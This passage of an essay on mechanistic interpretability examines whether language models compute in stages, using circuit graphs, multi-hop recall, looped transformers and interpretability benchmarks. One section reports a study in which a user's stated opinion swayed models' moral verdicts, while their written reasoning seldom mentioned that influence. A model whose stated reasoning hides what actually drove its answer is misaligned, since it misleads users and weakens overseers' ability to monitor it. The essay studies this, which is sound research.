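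Addition gives a clearer case of parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number from 90 to 99 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two results give the answer. The two paths supply different parts of the answer and neither has to finish first, whereas backup heads can partly replace the heads they resemble.

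When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, but the graph shows no such step. This may be relevant to Llama 3.1 8B, which still added almost perfectly after Sutter and colleagues removed the carry feature, though nobody has shown that the two models add in the same way.

The last-digit features also work outside arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they help the model predict the year 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, and the predicted year became 1998. One component can therefore take part in many computations, so its function on one prompt doesn't define a stage of the whole model.

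In the third case, the model prepares a result several words before using it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write towards "habit" instead, and the same kind of intervention had no effect at any other token. When the researchers injected a word in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the substitute may lack the right features.

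Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they studied involved several paths at once. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot show why a head attends where it does. For example, when a prompt asks for the opposite of "small", a crucial step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing where heads attend, and the graph does not show it.

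Anthropic later released open tools that let other researchers build such graphs and test them by changing feature values. Its interpretability team also developed lenses that decode concepts from intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably.

The team's main aim had long been to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but it has since shifted its focus towards research likely to help AI safety work within 18 months, Lindsey wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and to monitor reasoning that models do not write out. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes in research priorities do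 not show that networks lack stages.

### When the second fact comes too late

A model that looks up two facts in sequence must find the first while enough layers remain to look up the second. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, the "bridge entity", before it can reach Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question the model could still answer without the song or the word "performer".

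They looked for each name with a method called Patchscopes. A researcher copies an activation from the question into a second prompt, which encourages the model to describe whatever the activation represents, and sees whether the model writes "John Lennon". They then tried to repair failures by back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the activation at one token in a late layer.
2. Run the question again, and insert that activation at the same token in an earlier layer.
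3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, which gives the model a second chance to use layers that the information has already passed.

The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity could first be decoded at the last token of the song title, and the average layer at which the answer could first be decoded at the last token of the prompt. The failures are questions on which the model could recall each fact separately but could not combine them.

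| Model | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, failures | Answer, right answers | Failures rescued by back-patching the title token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected of a two-step process. Biran and colleagues suggest that failures happen when the first step finishes too late, because the remaining layers may not store the second fact. The evidence that the first step finishes late in failures is mixed. In two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes, and one of those models, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest rescue rate.

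The rescue rates are also best-case figures. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as rescued if any combination of late and early layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such combinations. Back-patching also appears to preserve 100% of the answers that were already right because only one combination has to preserve each answer. A fairer test would choose the layers on one set of questions and apply them to another. Repeating the search with activations from unrelated questions would show how many rescues come from disturbing the model in many ways and keeping the best result.

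Other work suggests that failures have more than one cause. *CaKE* (2025) separates cases where the model fails to use a fact in some contexts from those where it fails in every context. Back-patching helped with the first kind, perhaps by strengthening a weak signal. For the second kind, copying the activation from the first fact's position to the last token usually worked better. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes a way to build a similar repair into the model by letting lower layers attend to what higher layers computed at other positions.

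Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a failure that depends on training. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data, but only some also appeared in two-step questions.

| Had the model used the first fact in two-step training? | Had it used the second? | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
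|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eventually perfect |
| No | Yes | Improves late in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The first step was not the problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer 5 activation for a bridge entity with the activation for the same entity in a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model still answered correctly after the replacement, and its accuracy on new questions improved at about the same time. Replacing the activation with noise lowered performance, which shows that the model was using the activation.

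They trace the failure to the upper layers. When the model answers a single question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up a fact, and they have never learned to do this for facts that appeared only on their own in training. Further training just the upper layers, on single facts presented as activations instead of words, greatly reduced the failures. So did making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and running this block twice. In this model, at least, the two steps do happen in order, and this causes the failure because the fact needed for the second step is stored in layers that processing has already passed.

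The order is less clear in pretrained models when a question has more steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on correctly answered questions with up to four steps. The table gives the average layer at which each entity could first be decoded, before any filtering of noisy outputs.

| Steps | Llama 3 8B, first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B, final answer | GPT-J, first bridge entity | GPT-J, final answer |
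|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the final answer to a four-step question could be decoded before the first bridge entity. A model that resolved one fact after another would not produce this order. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, across several tokens, and that later attention layers select among them. Their proposal would fit the finding by Csordás and colleagues that models do not use more of their depth on questions with more steps.

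The averages for GPT-J do not show the same reversal. Decoding an entity also doesn't show that the model has derived it, because the last words of a question may suggest a likely answer before the model has followed the chain. Liu and colleagues required the model to get each separate fact right, but this does not rule out such guesses. A stronger test would be to change only the first bridge entity's activation and check whether the early signal for the answer also changes. If it doesn't, that signal cannot have come from the chain.

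### Networks that repeat their layers

Looped transformers run the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times. They are trained with this repetition, unlike the models in which researchers repeated a few layers after training. Their stages could therefore either repeat in every loop or spread across the loops.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four such models with ordinary ones. One of their measures was how widely each layer spreads its attention:

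mixing score = average over tokens of (entropy of attention / log of the number of tokens available)

A head that attends to only one token scores 0, and a head that attends equally to all available tokens scores 1. A head that divides its attention equally between two of four tokens scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

In ordinary transformers, this score follows a characteristic pattern across depth. A similar pattern recurred in each loop of three of the looped models, Ouro, Parcae and a converted version of Llama. In the converted Llama, extra layers before and after the loop handled the first and last stages, so the loop repeated only the middle ones. Ouro has no such layers, and the early layers of each loop after the first seemed to convert the residual stream back from a format suited to output. The fourth model, Huginn, did not resemble any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues knew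 of. They think this is because Huginn rescales the residual stream at every layer.

In many looped models, the repetition becomes stable because the stream approaches a fixed cycle. Suppose layer A halves a number and layer B adds 3. If the number is 6 at the start of a loop, A turns it into 3 and B turns it back into 6, so every later loop is identical. If it starts at any other number, each loop brings it closer to this cycle. Similarly, as the model's stream approaches its cycle, each layer receives nearly the same input in every loop, and its attention pattern stabilizes.

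Ouro never reached such a cycle, and its pattern drifted when it ran for more loops than it had in training. To test whether stability was responsible, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae that differed in how strongly one loop's state carried over to the next. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the pattern stayed the same for up to 128 loops, although training had used at most 16. With a factor of 1, the pattern drifted and predictions got worse. This experiment intervenes on the network's design, but the evidence for the stages themselves comes from measurements, and two loops can spread their attention equally widely while doing different things.

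In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) show that one loop through a model's layers does not always correspond to one step of the algorithm. They trained a two-layer block, applied repeatedly, to follow links in a small graph, such as from A to B to C, and report the node eight links away. The model's intermediate answer moved one link per loop in some runs and two in others. After reaching the target, it stayed there.

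To test whether they could control how many links a loop moves, Wu and colleagues froze a model and inserted a learned linear map between its sixth and seventh loops. The map changes each token's vector separately, so it cannot look up a link in the graph. One version made the seventh loop move one more link in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. Another made the same loop move two links in 98.2% of cases. Control weakened with repetition, and accuracy fell to 56.3% after three loops with the one-link map.

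They then asked what the changed state does inside the block. An attention head's output is αV, where α determines which tokens the head attends to and V is what it retrieves from them. Patching α and patching the whole output should have different effects:

- In the first run the model is at C, and C leads to D.
- In the second run the model is at A, and A leads to B. In this graph, C leads to E.
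- Copying only α into the second run should make the head look at C but read the second graph, so the answer should be E.
- Copying the whole output should bring the first run's answer with it, so the answer should be D.

Copying α gave E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the output gave D in 80.9%. The corresponding rates were 71.1% and 93.8% for a lightly retrained version of Ouro, tested on a story about who holds a letter. Both E and D are wrong answers to one of the runs, so the experiment separates choosing where to attend from retrieving the information there, without using a learned subspace. Exchanging attention patterns between the one-link and two-link runs also switched which node the model chose.

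Like other flexible maps, the learned map may put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. But Wu and colleagues found that models with different intermediate training allowed different kinds of control, which suggests that the map selects an ability the block already has. The natural runs also move one or two links at a time, which supports this interpretation.

Shared weights alone therefore cannot tell us whether a stage recurs. A loop may contain several stages, its function may depend on the state that enters it, and one function may take several loops. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes a model whose hidden state nearly repeats every four loops, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Treating each of that model's loops as a stage would divide the cycle in the wrong places.

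### Intervening on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each new token can depend on everything written so far, so a result from the last layer at one token can influence the first layer at the next. A computation can then continue for thousands of forward passes, and researchers often change sentences instead of layers.

To measure what one sentence contributes, a researcher can stop the text just before it, replace the sentence with one that has a different meaning, and let the model continue. Because models choose their words partly at random, this requires many continuations:

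effect of a sentence = share of right answers with it − share of right answers with a replacement

Suppose 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with the original sentence, and 50 of 100 do so with replacements. The effect is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. The researcher can let the model write the replacement, which keeps the text natural, or edit the sentence by hand, which gives more control over what changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of sentence-level analysis to find which steps most influence later reasoning.

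The measured effect of replacing a sentence includes everything that happens afterward. If the model corrects a wrong intermediate result two sentences later, the original sentence will appear unimportant, much like an attention head whose removal other heads compensate for. Changing the text also misses influences that never appear in it.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied such an influence in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the writer was. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek. But in samples of 500 responses, Gemma mentioned the user's suggestion in only 4 and DeepSeek in 113.

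Im and colleagues used the same finished response after both prompts, with and without the suggestion, because differences in wording between new responses would have made the models' activations hard to compare. At each token, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. Holding the text fixed resembles holding part B clean while disturbing part A. Because the response's words are identical in both runs, any remaining difference must have reached the prediction through the model's activations.

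They scored each patch by how much of that difference it removed:

recovery = 1 − KL divergence after the patch / KL divergence without it

If the average divergence is 0.50 without a patch and 0.40 with one, recovery is 20%. To decide where to patch, the researchers trained a small network to edit the activations so that the model's predictions matched those for the other prompt. The most influential edits were often at the words of the final question and at filler tokens, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. They then patched the model's own activations at those tokens.

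| Patched tokens | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The more influential of the two groups | 11.4% (filler) | 11.3% (question) |
| Question and filler together | 16.2% | 19.3% |

Recovery was about 2 to 8 times higher than from patching the same number of random tokens. The suggestion therefore affects the reasoning partly through tokens that have little meaning, as the planned rhyme did through a line break. But more than 80% of the difference remained. One likely reason is that the prompts differ in length, and the words of the suggestion have no counterpart in the other prompt. Later layers can therefore still attend to the suggestion after a patch meant to remove its influence. The influence may also be spread thinly over the rest of the response.

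Im and colleagues also tried training the editing network to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead of its predictions. The network then matched the activations better but the behaviour worse. In DeepSeek, recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4%, and in Gemma it became negative. An edit can therefore bring a model's activations closer to the target overall while missing the small differences that later layers use.

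Replacing a sentence in a model's written reasoning can show whether that step matters, but finding a step the model never writes down requires intervening on its activations. Interventions on activations may therefore become more important as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

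## Tests on networks whose workings are known

A method for finding stages can return a tidy sequence even when the network has none. Nobody can check the result in an ordinary trained network, because its true mechanism is unknown. Even the well-studied indirect-object circuit is an unreliable standard for checking a method. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped the activation of one component of GPT-2 small at a time. Swaps inside the published circuit changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for swaps outside it, and some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside. Researchers have therefore built networks whose mechanism they know in advance, to test whether their methods recover it.

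### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language limited to operations that suit a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers information from several tokens becomes an attention head. The compiler orders the operations by their dependencies, assigns them to layers, and gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream.

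Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Miller and colleagues used the same task to show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is identified.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects the current position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

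The compiled network has two layers. The first MLP marks the tokens and the second attention step computes the average, while the first attention step and the second MLP do nothing. The network therefore has two true stages, marking and averaging, and we can work out from the program what patching would find. The table gives the output at the last token, with "x a c x" as the clean input and "a a c x" as the counterfactual.

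| Intervention on the clean run | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Patch the first attention step or the second MLP | 1/2 |
| Patch the first MLP, let attention recompute | 1/4 |
| Patch the second attention step | 1/4 |
| Patch the first MLP, hold the second attention step clean | 1/2 |

Patching identifies the two working parts, and the held run shows that the first MLP acts only through the second attention step. But patching misses the program's second line because both inputs have the same positions, so the attention pattern is the same for both.

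Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity rather than giving each position its own direction. Even this restricted kind of training can therefore change how a network works, so that its original program is no longer an exact reference for checking explanations of it.

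### Training a network to hold a known circuit

Most weights in a compiled network are zero, which makes it very unlike a trained one. InterpBench addresses this with 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent. Of these, 85 hold circuits taken from compiled programs, and one holds a simplified indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained each network towards three goals:

- It gives the right answer when nobody intervenes.
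- After an interchange intervention on a circuit component, it gives the same answer as the known algorithm after the matching intervention.
- Its answer stays right when the researchers exchange a component outside the circuit.

The third goal was a new addition to an earlier training method. Without it, components outside the intended circuit often performed part of the computation, even though the components inside it passed every interchange test.

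The benchmark includes a trained version of the fraction-of-x program. The table shows how often replacing one component's activation changed the network's output by at least 0.05.

| Replacement | Components in the circuit | Components outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Value from another input | 100% | 0–9% |
| Mean | 71–80% | 0–9% |
| Zero | 72–97% | 0–43% |

Replacing a component's output with its value from another input cleanly separates relevant components from irrelevant ones, but replacing it with zero makes at least one irrelevant attention head look important. Most irrelevant components in the benchmark have small, nearly constant outputs, so zeroing them removes a constant that the rest of the network has adapted to.

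The usual test of faithfulness replaces everything outside the circuit at once, and the true circuit does badly on it. With means as replacements, almost no output stayed within 0.05 of the original. Gupta and colleagues point out that 84% stayed within 0.25 and 99% within 0.5, but the correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would always be within 0.5 of them. A researcher who relied on this test would probably reject the circuit that the network was trained to have.

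One possible reason is that so many replacements push the network into an abnormal state. Another is that training exchanged only one outside component at a time, so outside components may still matter in combination. Gupta and colleagues trained most of the later models by exchanging a random half of the outside components together, to discourage the network from learning backups.

They also used 16 of the networks to compare five methods of finding circuits automatically. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose patching makes little difference, performed best. A method that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from it, and one that uses a single gradient estimate performed worst.

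Gupta and colleagues seem to go too far in regarding the benchmark as a worst case, where a method that fails will also fail on large language models. They found that gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This could make gradient methods perform worse for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues warn that some methods may rely on features that only real models have. They take the safer view that success on compiled networks is a minimum requirement.

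### Why success may not carry over

These tests are easier to pass than they look. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured the interaction term, which is the gap between noising and denoising, in 129 compiled programs from InterpBench's repository. In 99 of them, the term was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

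In the fraction-of-x program, noising the first MLP lowers the output from 1/2 to 1/4, and denoising it raises the output from 1/4 to 1/2. The two effects are equal because the averaging step uses only the marks and the positions, and the positions are the same in both runs, so it doesn't matter which input the rest of the network has. An interaction can arise only when one operation uses two values that both change between the runs, for example when it compares two counts.

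In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the interaction for the strongest name mover head almost cancelled its denoising effect. A method that scores components one at a time could do perfectly on most compiled programs and still miss backup heads or heads that matter only in combination.

These measurements cover the compiled networks, not the ones that Gupta and colleagues trained, whose parts may interact more. The failed test on the trained fraction-of-x network is only weak evidence that they do, because many small independent shifts could also add up to more than 0.05.

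### A benchmark on ordinary language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses existing language models (GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) rather than ones built for testing. The four main tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Every input comes with fixed counterfactuals, so all methods must explain the same contrast. Anyone can submit a method to two public leaderboards, which score it on a private test set.

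The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks the network's connections by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top share k, for ten values from 0.1% to 100%, and calculates how much of the behaviour survives:

f(k) = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit difference, and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. One score is the area under f, which rewards finding components that help. The other, circuit-model distance, also counts components that oppose the answer:

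CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A perfect method scores 0. A ranking that recovers nothing until it includes every connection scores about 0.75, as random rankings often did. The score gives a lot of weight to large circuits, so a method that recovered nothing with 10% of the connections and everything with 20% would still score about 0.15.

As a check, Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known indirect-object circuit. For this network, the score is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

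| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| One gradient estimate, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| One gradient estimate, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
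| Gradients averaged between the two activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All the columns use the indirect-object task. Over all tasks, averaging gradients between the two inputs worked best. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than guessing on the known circuit, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also note that patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

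The table also shows that a low CMD, meaning that a circuit closely reproduces the model's behaviour, does not guarantee that the circuit is the true one. The gradient estimate with mean ablation had about nine times the CMD of its counterfactual version in GPT-2, yet it did slightly better on the known circuit. A single known network is too little evidence to rank methods with similar scores.

In the variable track, a method must find the features that carry one variable of a proposed algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in Gemma 2 on the colour questions, averaged over layers.

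| Features exchanged | Position of the right option | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 79% | 95% |
| Selected neurons | 56% | 89% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 48% | 76% |
| Whole activation | 43% | 62% |

DAS did best on most tasks, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. It helps DAS that it learns its subspace by maximising the measure used to score the benchmark, but the methods that select neurons and features also train on that measure.

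No method did well on the carried digit in two-digit addition. The results for Gemma 2 were at chance, and the best layer in Llama 3.1 reached 66%. The methods could have failed, or the models may not use a carry. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because how the models actually do addition isn't known.

### Checking for structure that is not there

Testing a method on a known circuit shows whether it misses something real. Checking whether it also reports things that don't exist requires a network, or a choice of components, with nothing to find. The circuit track uses random rankings for this. Untrained networks are a harder test, and both DAS and nonlinear maps have failed it because they succeeded even when the weights were random. According to Joshi and colleagues, automatic descriptions of features can also score highly on random structure.

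A researcher can make such comparisons precise with a statistical test that compares a circuit's score with the scores of random circuits of the same size. If 4 out of 99 random circuits do at least as well, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) found that knocking out the connections of the indirect-object circuit did more damage than knocking out the complete model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* later found much the same for heads. Removing more of a model therefore does not always do more damage, which makes damage from removal a risky statistic for such a test.

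### Many explanations for one small network

Even if a circuit outperforms every random one, other circuits may be equally good. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all such circuits in networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

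They ran two searches, one starting from circuits and the other from algorithms. In the first, they isolated every possible subnetwork and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the second, they proposed two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

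A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. In a toy example, a neuron's activation is x₁ + x₂, which is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Both interpretations fit the activations exactly, and later neurons can then have more than one interpretation too.

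The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The table covers networks trained on one logic gate, except those where the search found nothing.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number, starting from circuits | Median number, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping of an algorithm onto the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was not significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with only three neurons each before the output, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

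These counts overstate the disagreement. A circuit is counted again if one useless neuron is added to it. Two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons are also counted separately. Several circuits may also work because the network's mechanism is redundant, and finding more than one is then not a failure to identify that mechanism.

Two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly in the same network, which is the more serious result for claims about stages. Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen when the map between algorithm and network is flexible enough, but here it happened with maps that only sorted neuron activations into zeros and ones.

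If many circuits pass the same test, the one a search returns may depend on accidents of the data. A simple check is to repeat the search on different prompts. If two searches each select 20 connections and 15 are the same, they share 15 of the 25 distinct connections, or 60%. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* cites this paper and work by Miller and colleagues for the finding that circuit evaluations vary a lot with the ablation method, the kind of prompt and the data sample.

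### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which alternative explanations they have excluded. They compare interpretability to studying two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. On this view, the thousands of explanations for the XOR network are a sign that the tests so far are too weak, and a researcher who announces one explanation as the mechanism is choosing arbitrarily.

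On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the effects of the interventions one cares about. Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on these grounds. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point out that physicists have long accepted something similar. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different quantities to describe the world but make identical predictions.

In the XOR experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out and testing it in several independent ways. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

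I think the pragmatic view is right about control and much less convincing about stages.

Two explanations that predict the same effect are equally useful to someone who wants to suppress a behaviour. But a claim about stages is that one part of the network computes a particular result and another part uses it, so two algorithms with different intermediate results can't both be correct. The claim can still hold without a unique explanation if every explanation that passes the tests includes the stage in question, even if they place it in different neurons.

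The comparison with physics is also limited, because the two versions of mechanics agree on every possible experiment, whereas two explanations of a network may agree only on the experiments run so far. For example, a chain and its rival make the same predictions when one part is patched at a time, but different predictions when one part is disturbed and the other is held at its clean value.
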